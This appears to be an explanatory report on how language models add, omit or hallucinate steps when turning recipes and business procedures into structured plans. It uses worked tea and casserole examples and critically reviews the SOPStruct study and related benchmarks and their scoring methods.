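# Hallucinated steps in procedure plans written by language models

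## What counts as a hallucinated step

A hallucinated step is an instruction that a language model adds to a plan although the source text neither contains it nor calls for it. People use these models to turn recipes, business processes and laboratory protocols into plans that a person can follow or a computer can run, and the added steps often look sensible. In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show a model adding an oven-preheating step to a casserole recipe that doesn't mention one. Such an addition hardly matters in a home kitchen, but it matters more in standard operating procedures, the paper's main subject. These are written instructions for routine work, often made binding by industry regulations, and an extra approval step would change them without anyone intending it.

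Take a recipe for tea in three lines:

1. Pour boiling water over a tea bag in a mug.
2. Leave it for four minutes.
3. Take out the bag.

This is the source procedure, the text that the model receives and has to turn into a plan. Suppose the model returns five steps.

| Plan step | Label |
|---|---|
| Boil the water | implied |
| Warm the mug | unsupported |
| Pour the boiling water over the tea bag in the mug | stated |
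| Take out the bag | stated |
| Add milk | unsupported |
| *(nothing for "Leave it for four minutes")* | omitted |

Any plan step that the source procedure does not state is an added step, and this plan has three. Boiling the water is an implied step, because line 1 requires boiling water. Warming the mug and adding milk are unsupported steps, because the recipe neither states nor requires them. The four-minute wait is an omitted step, and without it the drink will be pale.

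Two rates measure the plan's errors. S is the number of source steps (3), P is the number of plan steps (5), and M is the number of plan steps that match a source step (2).

- Added-step rate = (P − M) / P = 3/5 = 60%
- Omitted-step rate = (S − M) / S = 1/3 = 33%

In information retrieval terms, M/P is precision and M/S is recall, so the added-step rate is one minus precision and the omitted-step rate is one minus recall. A plan can have a perfect score on one rate and a poor score on the other, so reporting only one can make a flawed plan look perfect. A plan that consists only of "Pour boiling water over a tea bag in a mug" has an added-step rate of zero and an omitted-step rate of 67%. A ten-step plan that includes all three lines of the recipe, plus a warmed mug, a saucer, a biscuit and four other extras, has an omitted-step rate of zero and an added-step rate of 70%.

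If each source step can match only one plan step, at most S of a plan's P steps can match, where S is the number of source steps. A plan longer than its source therefore has an added-step rate of at least 1 − S/P, whatever it contains. For a five-step plan from a three-line recipe, that is at least 40%. Splitting line 1 into "put the tea bag in the mug" and "pour the water over it" raises the rate even though the model has invented nothing. A scorer who counts whole steps will also miss lost details, as when a plan keeps the second line of the recipe as "let it steep" but omits the four minutes.

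A high added-step rate is not always a bad sign, because written instructions leave out much of what people take for granted. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of having to open a fridge before taking anything out. One of the worked examples in the paper's prompts starts from five instructions: walk to the home office, turn on the light, grab a book, sit in the chair, start to read. The matching program for a simulated household agent has nine steps, adding walking to the light, finding the light, finding the book and finding the chair. That is an added-step rate of 44% with no omissions, and every addition serves a stated step. Unsupported steps therefore need a separate count. In the tea plan they make up 2/5, or 40%.

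Deciding whether a step is implied or unsupported takes judgement. A workable test is to delete the step and see whether the stated steps can still be carried out. Line 1 fails without boiled water, so boiling the water is an implied step. Warming the mug is unsupported, since line 1 still works if the mug is cold.

### Two tasks called zero-shot planning

Much of the research on added steps uses zero-shot prompts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, defines a zero-shot prompt as an instruction in ordinary language with no demonstrations. Zero-shot planning therefore means asking for a plan without showing the model an example of one. When the prompt also prescribes no output structure, the request is unconstrained. The model then determines how many steps to write, how detailed to make them, and where the procedure begins and ends, which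 leaves plenty of room for added steps such as warming a mug.

Huang and colleagues use "zero-shot" in their title to mean that they did no further training, but their prompts included one example task with its plan, which is one-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definition.

A bigger confusion concerns what the model is given to read. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues gave the model only the name of a task, such as "make breakfast". They deliberately left out the dataset's written instructions for each task because they wanted to test what knowledge the model already had. With only a goal in the prompt, there is no source text to check the plan against, so a step such as opening the fridge can only be judged by whether it helps get breakfast made.

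They then ran a side experiment with the instructions included. They scored each generated program by finding the longest sequence of steps it shared, in order, with a human-written one, and dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the longer program. This overlap rose from 24.7% to 32.9% for the Codex model and from 24.1% to 31.1% for GPT-3. These gains are modest in absolute terms but larger relative to the ceiling, since two people's programs for the same task never overlapped by more than 48.9%. Added and omitted steps both lower the score, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

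Two large benchmarks from 2026 test planning from a goal. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) drew 7,000 test procedures from web pages and gave the model the goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. A second model then looked for any "critical failure", meaning an omission, an extra action or another deviation bad enough to stop the reader reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable. This judge uses the web page's procedure as a reference but accepts a different plan that works. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, and its judge explicitly accepts harmless additions. The strongest model tested in *StepBench*, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote plans free of critical failures for 92.1% of goals.

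That score shows that a current model knows how to do many things, but it is little evidence of whether the same model would avoid adding steps to a text it was given. One *StepBench* example concerns turning all-purpose flour into cake flour. The plan, from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, ended by storing the flour in an airtight container, which the wikiHow procedure does not include. The judge faulted the plan for leaving out the cornstarch. If the prompt had contained the wikiHow text and asked for a plan of it, storing the flour in the container would have been an unsupported step. Such steps may even come from a model's wide knowledge of how people usually do things.

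The labels also depend on the pair of text and plan, not on the step alone. In an example from *How2Everything*, the reference procedure for glazed nuts starts with preheating the slow cooker and the model's plan leaves this out, so preheating is an omitted step. *How2Everything* also requires each plan to have as many steps as its reference, so P equals S. If the plans were scored step by step, the two rates would have to be equal, because for each reference step the plan omits, it must contain one step that isn't in the reference.

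### Output forms and constraints

The simplest form a plan can take is free text, either a paragraph or a numbered list in ordinary language. Free text has no fixed parts, so it can include a friendly introduction or a serving suggestion as easily as anything else.

A code-style plan is a program in which each step is a function call with arguments, such as `pour("boiling water", "tea bag")` followed by `wait(minutes=4)`. The arguments tie ingredients and quantities to the action that uses them. Unless someone gives the model a list of functions, though, it can make up a step like `add("milk")` as easily in code as in prose.

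BPMN is a standard language for diagramming processes as tasks, events and branching points. The Object Management Group's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) describes it as a flowchart-like notation for the people who run a process, precise enough to translate into software. A BPMN diagram of the tea recipe would have a start event, three tasks and an end event, and a reasonable scorer would not count the start and end events as added steps.

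In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), the steps are nodes, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Garg and colleagues write this as G = (V, E), where V is the set of subtasks and E is the set of arrows. The graph can show that two steps can be done at the same time, such as boiling the water and putting the bag in the mug. It can't contain loops, so a step like "add sugar until it tastes right" must be reworded to fit.

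A schema is a fixed list of fields that the output must contain, usually in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Garg and colleagues ask for a name, a description, dependencies, inputs, inputs from dependencies, an output and a category for every subtask. The model must fill in every required field, even when the source gives no value for it. The step "Leave it for four minutes" has no stated output, so the model has to make a small invention, perhaps "steeped tea".

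Choosing a form is one way to constrain a model. Of the other ways, the most direct is an instruction to stick to the text, such as "use only the steps in the recipe". This addresses the content itself, but nothing enforces it, so the model may not follow it.

A format constraint, such as "Answer in JSON", restricts the shape of the output but not its content. It doesn't exclude unwanted steps, because `{"step": "Add milk"}` is valid JSON even when the plan shouldn't include milk.

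A closed vocabulary restricts content by making the model choose from a fixed list of permitted steps, labels or values. In VirtualHome, the household simulator that Huang and colleagues used, 42 basic actions combine with objects to give 47,522 permitted steps, and nothing outside that list can enter a runnable plan. This restriction should help, since *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that hallucination is rarer in tasks where the model selects from predefined options than in open-ended writing. But a list can be too short. If it has "pour" and "remove" but no "wait", the plan must drop the four-minute wait or replace it with another action. Huang and colleagues saw programs break off early partly because the simulator had no action close enough to the one the model generated. In the reading example, "a book" also becomes "novel", presumably because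 the simulator used that name.

Constrained decoding enforces a required format by blocking, at each token, every continuation that would break it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this as masking the tokens that would violate a grammar, a text pattern or a JSON schema. Developers can buy this ready-made from companies such as Anthropic, which promises in *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Claude models, that the required fields will be present and of the right type. Constrained decoding can also enforce a closed vocabulary if the schema lists the permitted values. Most of the work in enforcing "only what the recipe contains" is turning the recipe's steps into such a list, which somebody has to do first.

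Tests of tool calling, in which a model has to name a function and fill in its arguments, show that valid output can still be incorrect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared outputs with and without schema-constrained decoding. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time without the schema, and adding it changed their correctness by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised validity by 15.5 points and correctness by 5.5. The constraint probably fixed the form of some calls that were already right in substance, while others became well-formed but stayed wrong. Tool calls are not plans, but the constraint works the same way on both, so a plan can fit its schema and still contain a hallucinated step.

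### Competing meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers apply the word "hallucination" to quite different failures. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term came into the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. Alansari and Luqman set out the usual subdivision, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds a date for the manuscript that is missing from the reference answer but may well be right.

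"Add milk" is extrinsic in this sense. "Leave it for two minutes" would be intrinsic, and it would count in both rates because the plan would include a step that the recipe does not support and omit the four-minute wait.

Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the word "hallucination" assumes a reference world, which determines what is true for the task, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in that world. Their scheme shows how much the tea example assumes. Nothing in the recipe makes "add milk" false. Claims that the source leaves open are "unknown", and Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat them as hallucinations. The milk becomes an error only if we also assume that the recipe is complete and read the plan as claiming that the recipe includes adding milk, which is then false. Without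 the assumption that the recipe is complete, a poor addition is what they would call a planning error, a bad choice by a model whose information is correct.

Other definitions don't refer to a source text. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) is about planning how to recover a computer network after an attack. It defines a hallucinated action as one that does not reduce the expected time remaining to finish the task, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Its example is patching a vulnerability that does not exist. By this standard, boiling the water is fine, and so is adding milk if the goal is milky tea. A pointless step would count as a hallucination even if the model had copied it faithfully from the recipe.

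*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) uses a physical test for robot systems that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movement. It defines an action hallucination as an action that breaks a physical or environmental constraint, such as a movement through a solid obstacle. A plan hallucination is a sequence that contains such an action or fails to reach the goal. Adding milk is physically possible, so it doesn't break this kind of constraint. Pouring boiling water is impossible if nobody has boiled any, so under this definition leaving out the implied boiling step causes a hallucination, and adding the step prevents it.

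*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines "procedural hallucinations" as failures to carry out a checkable specification in the prompt even though the prompt contains the right value. Despite the similar name, these are different from hallucinated steps in a plan. In the paper's tests, the prompt assigns a value to a name, continues with filler, and then asks for the value. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 right; repeating the assignment close to the question raised this to 399. In the tea example, the closest match is a plan that changes four minutes to two. Adding milk would qualify only if the prompt had ruled out additions, and the formal definition excludes whole plans anyway because it covers only single-token answers.

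*DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase in yet another sense, to mean that a conversational agent departs from its prescribed process while each of its utterances sounds plausible. In one of the paper's simplified examples, the agent skips a step by announcing that an apartment viewing is booked before asking which apartment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is broader still, and lists omitted, irrelevant and misordered subgoals together as causes of "reasoning hallucinations". If all these errors are counted together, a method that stops a model from adding some steps but makes it drop others could show no improvement or a large one, depending on how many additions it prevents and how many omissions it causes.

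From here on, a hallucinated step is an unsupported one, meaning that the source procedure neither states nor requires it, even if it is true, possible or helpful. Whether readers mind a helpful unsupported step is a separate dispute. Implied steps are additions but not hallucinations. This report names omitted steps separately and gives them a separate rate.

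## The study that compared four ways of planning from one text

The casserole recipe with the extra preheating step comes from an experiment published in March 2025 by Garg and colleagues at JP Morgan's AI research group. They had GPT-4 turn the same written procedures into four kinds of plan. Zero-shot plans came from an unconstrained prompt, as in the household planner of Huang and colleagues. Code-style plans followed ProgPrompt, a method of writing robot plans as programs. BPMN plans described a process diagram in lines of text joined by arrows. The team's own method, SOPStruct (short for "SOP Structuring", where SOP means standard operating procedure), produced a graph.

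The team concluded that open-ended prompts make hallucinated steps more likely and that constraints reduce them. This may well be true, but the team didn't count the hallucinated steps, and on one of the three datasets the unconstrained plans scored well above both the code and the diagrams.

### How SOPStruct turns a text into a graph

SOPStruct first splits the procedure into segments. GPT-4 reads the whole document and uses shifts in context to mark where each segment starts and ends. An ordinary program then copies out the text between the marks, so the wording reaches the next stage unchanged. Garg and colleagues added the segmentation stage because, they write, a model that converts a long procedure in one go captures the outline but loses the details, even when the document fits in its context window. Segments that are still too long can be split again in the same way.

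GPT-4 then breaks each segment into subtasks and writes a JSON record for each one, with the seven fields listed earlier. For the last line of the casserole recipe, which is to bake the dish at 350°F for an hour, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "bake",
  "description": "Bake at 350°F for 1 hour",
  "dependencies": ["dot_with_butter"],
  "inputs": ["oven"],
  "inputs_from_dependencies": {"dot_with_butter": "dotted mixture"},
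  "output": ["casserole"],
  "category": "Information Processing"
}
```

The "inputs" field lists what is available from the start, and "inputs from dependencies" lists what earlier subtasks produce. The recipe never mentions an oven, but a model may add one because it has a field for inputs to fill in.

The category field takes one of five values. "Human Input" is for information from the user, "Information Processing" for analysing or manipulating data, and "Decision" for judgements and conclusions. "Information Extraction" means searching for information that the SOP does not explicitly provide, and "Knowledge" means general background. The last two allow material from outside the text, so a model could label "look up the safe temperature for egg dishes" as "Information Extraction" without breaking the schema's rules. The record also has no field for a subtask's source sentence, so finding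 the additions requires comparing the plan with the text by hand.

Next, SOPStruct joins the subtasks from all the segments into one DAG, with an arrow for every dependency. In the team's example, a bicycle supplier can buy parts and start assembling at the same time once it accepts an order, so the graph branches there.

The last stage checks the graph, partly with software that involves no language model. Garg and colleagues automatically translate each graph into a planning problem in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language for specifying the starting facts, the available actions and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It can execute a subtask once the subtask's inputs are available, which makes the outputs available. It can also pass a value from one variable to another where the graph maps them together.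 Any input that doesn't come from another subtask counts as available from the start. The goal is to obtain the outputs of all the subtasks.

If the planner succeeds, the graph passes the check that the paper calls the structured plan score. Two related checks cover the connections between subtasks. The dependency score tests whether a subtask takes data only from the subtasks it lists as dependencies, and the inputs-from-dependencies score tests whether that data matches those subtasks' outputs.

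GPT-4 gives three further scores by comparing the plan with the source procedure. The initial-state score measures whether the plan starts from the right inputs. The goal-state score measures whether it ends with the right results (the outputs that no later subtask uses). The completeness score measures whether it leaves out any critical details. Zero-shot, code-style and BPMN plans have no graph for the planner to work on, so GPT-4 also judges their structure, and they have no dependency scores.

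### The corn casserole in four versions

The paper's one worked comparison uses a recipe with four instructions:

1. Mix both cans of corn with the crackers, the egg, 2 teaspoons of melted butter and the pepper.
2. Put the mixture in a buttered baking dish.
3. Dot it with the other 4 teaspoons of butter.
4. Bake at 350°F for 1 hour.

The table labels every step that the paper prints or reports.

| Plan | Step | Label |
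|---|---|---|
| Code-style | Mix corn, crackers, egg, melted butter, pepper | stated |
| | Place mixture in buttered baking dish | stated |
| | Dot mixture with remaining butter | stated |
| | Bake mixture (350, 60) | stated |
| BPMN | Mix both cans of corn | stated, but four ingredients missing |
| | *(nothing for line 2)* | omitted |
| | Dot with remaining 4 teaspoons of butter | stated |
| | Bake at 350°F for 1 hour | stated |
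| Zero-shot | Gather the ingredients | implied |
| | Melt 2 teaspoons of butter | implied |
| | Mix corn, crackers, egg, melted butter, pepper | stated |
| | *(steps not printed)* | unknown |
| | Preheat the oven | arguably implied |
| | Remove from the oven | implied |
| | Let it cool before serving | unsupported |
| SOPStruct | Gather corn, crackers and so on (subtask 1) | implied |
| | *(subtasks 2 to 5 not printed)* | unknown |
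| | Bake at 350°F for 1 hour (subtask 6) | stated |

The code-style plan is the neatest, with one function call for each line of the recipe. Its added-step and omitted-step rates are both zero. But the program leaves out the quantities of corn and butter, so a cook who had only the program wouldn't know how much butter was "remaining". One function is called `dot`, a verb from the recipe that is unlikely to be in any standard list of cooking actions. GPT-4 probably had no fixed list to choose from, so it could have written `preheat` as well.

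The BPMN plan adds nothing either. Its first task keeps the corn but drops the crackers, egg, melted butter and pepper, as a note in the figure says. Neither the note nor the paper's discussion mentions that the baking dish is missing too. The diagram goes straight from mixing to dotting with butter, which omits line 2 of the recipe. Counting whole steps, the omitted-step rate is 25%, which seems low for a plan that would have someone bake two cans of corn topped with butter without a dish.

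The figure prints three steps of the zero-shot plan, followed by an ellipsis. Preheating, removal from the oven and cooling appear only in a note that labels them as hallucinations. Because the middle of the plan is missing, readers can't calculate its exact added-step rate. The visible text also contains additions that the note doesn't mention. These include gathering the ingredients, which is necessary for mixing them, and melting the butter, which line 1 requires. The plan also gives a total of 6 teaspoons of butter, which isn't in the recipe but is the correct sum of 2 and 4.

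Taking the dish out of the oven is also implied, because a casserole left in a hot oven bakes for longer than an hour. Of the five additions, only letting the dish cool before serving is clearly unsupported, because all four instructions can be followed without it and some people like their casserole hot.

In this example the omissions do more damage than the additions. A cook who followed the zero-shot plan would presumably make a corn casserole, but one who followed the BPMN plan would not. In a regulated business procedure, additions could easily do as much damage as omissions, or more.

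The figure shows only the first and last of what appear to be six SOPStruct subtasks. If each line of the four-line recipe can match only one subtask, at least two of the six are added steps, a rate of at least 33%. These may all be harmless implied steps. The first subtask is gathering the ingredients, which Garg and colleagues don't treat as a hallucination here or in the zero-shot plan. SOPStruct avoided the cooling step, since its final subtask is baking, but preheating could be among the four subtasks the figure doesn't show.

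### Does "bake at 350°F" imply preheating?

The last line, read literally, requires the casserole to spend an hour at 350°F, which it can't do if it goes into a cold oven. But most casseroles don't need a preheated oven, according to *Do I Seriously Have to Preheat the Oven?* (2014), a column from Illinois Extension, a university's public education service. In a cold oven, they spend the first 5 to 15 minutes at a lower temperature and take longer than the recipe indicates. Soufflés and other egg dishes do need preheating, or they fall flat. This casserole has one egg and two cans of corn, so it isn't much like a soufflé.

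The deletion test gives a slightly ambiguous result for preheating. Without it, a cook can still carry out all four lines, but the stated hour will be too short. It makes more sense to call preheating an implied step, because the recipe's baking time assumes a hot oven. But labelling it unsupported is also reasonable, and two scorers who disagreed would report different rates of unsupported steps for the same plan.

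Recipe writers don't agree on whether to include preheating the oven as a step. In *Corn Casserole*, from the US government's healthy-eating website MyPlate, it is the second step, after washing hands. MyPlate's *Broccoli and Corn Bake* leaves it out and gives only the instruction to bake the dish at 350°F for 40 minutes. Tarrant County Public Health's *Broccoli and Corn Casserole*, which is almost the same dish, has preheating as step 1. WVU Extension's *Broccoli and Corn Bake* (2021) lists several things to do before cooking, starting with reading the recipe.

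The Tarrant County recipe includes a step for preheating the oven, but the MyPlate broccoli recipe does not. GPT-4 would therefore have made an omission if it had left the step out of a plan for the first recipe, and an addition if it had included the step in a plan for the second. A model that has learned from thousands of recipes has seen both versions many times, so it might write the step whether or not the source contains it.

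### The scores on three datasets

Garg and colleagues ran all four methods on three datasets, which they rank from simplest to most complex: tasks about API calls (requests to software functions), recipes from the RecipeNLG collection, and written descriptions of business processes. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Score | Zero-shot | Code-style | BPMN | SOPStruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
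| API calls | Structure | 66 | 89.65 | 84 | 100 |
| | Initial state | 52.17 | 94.34 | 85.67 | 95.65 |
| | Goal state | 51.09 | 83.48 | 89.57 | 97.82 |
| | Completeness | 50.0 | 72.83 | 78.47 | 95.65 |
| Recipes | Structure | 73.39 | 90.42 | 76.35 | 100 |
| | Initial state | 94.35 | 92.95 | 82.50 | 96.66 |
| | Goal state | 77.17 | 90.13 | 79.46 | 93.33 |
| | Completeness | 59.13 | 89.24 | 78.15 | 92.52 |
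| Business processes | Structure | 80.78 | 66.17 | 62.19 | 100 |
| | Initial state | 92.17 | 90.48 | 92.11 | 95.65 |
| | Goal state | 86.09 | 87.39 | 86.71 | 95.65 |
| | Completeness | 71.74 | 55.65 | 52.31 | 94 |

SOPStruct has the highest score in every row, and it got 100% on both dependency checks for all three datasets. Zero-shot planning came last on every score for the API tasks. On recipes it came last on three of the four scores but beat code and BPMN on the initial state, perhaps because a zero-shot plan tends to open by listing all the ingredients, as the casserole plan did.

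The ranking changes on business processes, where zero-shot plans scored 71.74% on completeness, against 55.65% for code and 52.31% for BPMN. They scored 80.78% on structure, against 66.17% and 62.19%. The scores for initial and goal states were nearly level, so the code and the diagrams mostly had the right initial and goal states but seem to have lost details in between.

The completeness of the code-style plans fell especially sharply, from 89.24% on recipes to 55.65% on business processes. A line in a recipe can often be written as a verb with a few objects, but a description of a business process involves many people, conditions and exceptions. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the code-style plan for reporting accidents left out the volunteer fire brigade and the volunteer water rescue service, both of which appear in the text. GPT-4 may have shortened the step much as a programmer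 would, to something like `notify(aid_organisations)`.

The paper's discussion doesn't make this reversal very clear. It compares the code-style plans with SOPStruct's and notes only that zero-shot planning did "comparatively better" on recipes and business processes. A reader who skipped the tables could easily conclude that code and BPMN beat zero-shot planning throughout. The discussion also ranks code above BPMN in general, but BPMN scored higher on both completeness and goal state in the API tasks.

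The paper gives no sample sizes or error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the differences are. Judging by the decimals in the scores, the samples may have been small. All nine zero-shot scores for initial state, goal state and completeness exactly match averages that could come from 23 procedures marked in steps of five points. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, one procedure could move a score by more than four points. The 16-point gap in completeness between zero-shot and code on business processes would then be equivalent to fewer than four procedures.

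### Do the scores show that constraints reduce hallucination?

Garg and colleagues write that BPMN and code-style plans "exhibit fewer procedural hallucinations" than zero-shot plans. To show this, they would need to count the steps added in each plan, excluding steps that the text implies. They report no such count for any dataset, so the casserole example is the only evidence they present.

The completeness score can't replace a count of added steps because it measures omissions. GPT-4's task was to look for critical details missing from the plan, so the ten-step tea plan described earlier would deserve full marks despite its added saucer and biscuit. The zero-shot score of 59.13% on recipes therefore suggests that those plans left out a good deal, which is odd because the paper's main criticism of them is that they add too much. GPT-4 may also have deducted marks for additions without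 being asked to, or zero-shot planning may both add steps and drop details. The tables fit either explanation.

The goal-state score comes closest to detecting added steps, at least at the end of a plan. If the last step is to let the casserole cool, the final result is a cooled casserole instead of a freshly baked one, and GPT-4 might mark that as a mismatch. On recipes, zero-shot plans had the lowest goal-state score, 77.17% compared with 90.13% for code. But BPMN scored only 79.46% even though its casserole plan ended with baking, as the recipe does, so something other than added serving steps must be able to lower the score.

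The structure scores are not directly comparable, because the planner scored SOPStruct, at 100%, while GPT-4 scored the other three methods. SOPStruct's records list their inputs and outputs in the form the planner needs. GPT-4 had to judge from ordinary prose whether one step led properly to the next, and it may have scored some sound plans too low. Using GPT-4 to score all four methods would have been fairer, and SOPStruct might or might not have kept its lead. The problem doesn't affect the reversal on business processes, since GPT-4 scored all three methods involved.

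Even if SOPStruct does produce fewer hallucinated steps, the experiment can't show why. Unlike zero-shot planning, SOPStruct works on short segments, fills in a schema and builds a graph, and the team didn't run an ablation, a test in which one component is removed at a time. They credit the detailed schema with mitigating hallucinations when they describe the method, but when they discuss the results, they suggest as a hypothesis that segmentation accounts for the improvement.

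Segmentation seems the more likely cause of the higher completeness. A model that sees one paragraph at a time has less opportunity to skip the water rescue service, but this would help prose plans as much as JSON ones. Two more runs would have largely settled this, one asking for prose plans of the separate segments and one applying the schema to the whole text. If segmented prose had reached 90% on completeness, there would be little reason to credit the graph.

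The comparison between zero-shot and code-style plans has a similar weakness. Garg and colleagues describe the other methods as relying on structured prompts or examples, but they don't print the prompts. If the code-style prompt included a worked example with no preheating in it, GPT-4 could have learned to stick to the text from that example rather than from the code format.

### An invented step that passes the planner

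SOPStruct's perfect structure scores don't rule out hallucinated steps, as a small graph shows. Suppose that the preheating step is hallucinated, and that a simplified plan for the casserole contains these three subtasks.

| Subtask | Inputs | Inputs from dependencies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill dish | mixture, buttered dish | none | filled dish |
| Preheat | oven | none | hot oven |
| Bake | none | filled dish, hot oven | casserole |

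No subtask produces the mixture, the buttered dish or the oven, so the planner treats them as available from the start. It can execute "Fill dish", which produces the filled dish, and "Preheat", which produces the hot oven. "Bake" now has both of its inputs, so the planner executes it and obtains the casserole. The planner has then reached every output in the graph, so the plan passes. It also passes the dependency checks, because "Bake" lists both other subtasks as dependencies and its inputs match their outputs.

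If we delete "Preheat" and let "Bake" use the oven directly, the planner still finds a valid sequence and the score is still 100%. It will find one for any graph that has no loops and whose inputs all match up, whatever the steps are. When the graph contains the invented "Preheat" step, the plan must include it, because the planner's goal includes the output of every subtask, and one of those outputs is a hot oven.

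The planner can execute even a step unrelated to cooking. If the model adds "Read the horoscope", with a newspaper as input and a prediction as output, the planner assumes that the newspaper is available and executes the subtask. Garg and colleagues mention additional checks that the outputs align with the procedure's goals, but don't describe them. Such a check might catch the horoscope, since no other subtask uses the prediction. It would be less likely to catch the hot oven, since "Bake" uses it.

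Omissions can pass the check in the same way. If the model leaves out dotting the mixture with butter and connects the steps on either side, the graph is still sound. The planner does catch faulty connections between steps, such as a baking step that needs a "warm oven" when only a "hot oven" is available and nothing maps one to the other. This is useful for a company that wants to run the plan as software. Garg and colleagues claim only that a graph that passes is sound, with well-structured dependencies, and the check is enough to show that.

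Only GPT-4's three scores could therefore detect invented content, and an added preheating step probably wouldn't lower those either. The step removes nothing from the recipe, so completeness is unaffected, and the final output is still a casserole. The initial state gains an oven that the text doesn't mention, but the instructions for that score allow for differences in meaning between the two lists, and few judges would object to an oven in a recipe for a baked dish. A plan could contain the step that Garg and colleagues call a hallucination and still get full marks on all six scores.

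### Why zero-shot planning did worst on the "simplest" tasks

Garg and colleagues were surprised that zero-shot planning had its worst results on the API tasks. They suggest that its open-ended nature made hallucinations more likely there, while recipes and business descriptions limit what the model can infer. The zero-shot completeness scores support this explanation, rising from 50% on API tasks to 59.13% on recipes and 71.74% on business processes, and a richer text does leave fewer gaps to fill. However, completeness measures omissions rather than hallucinations, and the paper's only worked example of hallucination is a recipe, from one of the supposedly more constrained datasets.

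A simpler explanation may be that the API tasks include no written procedure, so the model has to work out every step itself. The tasks come from *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which each item has a question, a list of available tools, the correct sequence of calls and the final answer. In one item, the task is to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster measuring 3.4 feet on each side. The correct solution takes four calls, none of which are given in the question: find the area of the square, divide it by 2, divide the result by pi, and take the square root.

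This is planning from a goal, and it isn't particularly simple. The benchmark has 1,415 maths problems of this kind, averaging 5.1 calls each, and 446 coding tasks, averaging 2.1. Basu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, got the whole sequence right only 28% of the time. They included one or three worked examples in every prompt because the notation for passing one call's result to the next was new to most of the models. Without these examples, GPT-4 could have done badly just because the prompt didn't show the answer format.

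Some caution is needed because Garg and colleagues may have used an earlier edition of the benchmark with different items. They may also have rewritten the questions as procedures without mentioning it, since they describe the benchmark's contents as "procedural instructions". Even so, the benchmark includes the correct calls for every item, so they could have counted the extra and missing calls in each plan directly. Instead they used the same six scores as for the other datasets, none of which compares a plan with the correct sequence.

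### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4 was two years old when the study came out, and by late 2026 it is several generations behind current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with a newer one. The team's next system still ran on GPT-4, and in the main text of *PADME*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported only how well it carried out procedures from start to finish.

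*Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026) describes a pipeline that began with 750 BPMN diagrams, of which 387 passed validation. A ChatGPT model wrote a description of each process, and several language models tried to rebuild the diagrams from these descriptions. When a description lacked detail, the models tended to "interpolate missing elements", so names and labels no longer matched the original. A strict diagram format evidently doesn't stop a model from filling gaps. But the experiment had no prose plans for comparison, so BPMN may still lead to fewer invented details than free text.

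A current model might at least be a better judge than GPT-4, and one test in *StepBench* gives some idea of how good. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of each procedure with a step from another procedure in the same category, then asked models to find the replacement. GPT-5.6-sol found it 66.5% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 71.1%. The models saw only the goal and the altered list of steps. The task should be much easier with the source procedure to compare against, if someone asks the model to look for additions.

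## Experiments where the text contradicts what usually happens

The usual explanation for added steps is that a language model has learned from a huge number of procedures, many of them alike, so its plan can follow the typical version instead of the one in the prompt. When the prompt doesn't mention a step, as the casserole recipe didn't mention preheating, nothing in the prompt contradicts the typical version.

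Hallucinated steps may also come from an ambiguous request. "Turn this recipe into a plan" can mean copying the steps into a new format, or adding steps until a beginner could follow them. A compliance officer wants the copy, but a nervous cook may prefer the fuller version. Chang and colleagues allow some added steps in their grading guide. In one example, a plan for a fruit dip ends with cleaning up and storing the leftovers. The reference procedure doesn't mention leftovers, but they accept storing them as a reasonable extra step. A model trained to satisfy that guide would not be penalized for adding it.

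### How much of this researchers have tested

Habit can explain added steps only if a model has learned the typical procedure and follows common patterns even when the prompt calls for something else. Some evidence supports both conditions, though most of it comes from factual questions.

Kvapil and Fajčík (2025), in *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked the Mixtral model for recipes for 20 named dishes and compared each result with 18 recipes from the web. Annotators found exact matches for all but eight of the 247 ingredients, and extra searches found recipes containing those eight. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since a search for almost any dish plus almost any ingredient will find a recipe.

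The steps were harder to trace. About 8% never had an exact match, including "remove from oven", which also came up with the casserole. In 27 comparisons for a baked meat loaf, annotators found this step worded differently five times and found no match 22 times. Most of the human authors didn't state it, so Mixtral wasn't simply reproducing the typical recipe for that dish. It may have picked up the step from baking recipes in general, or inferred that the cook would need it.

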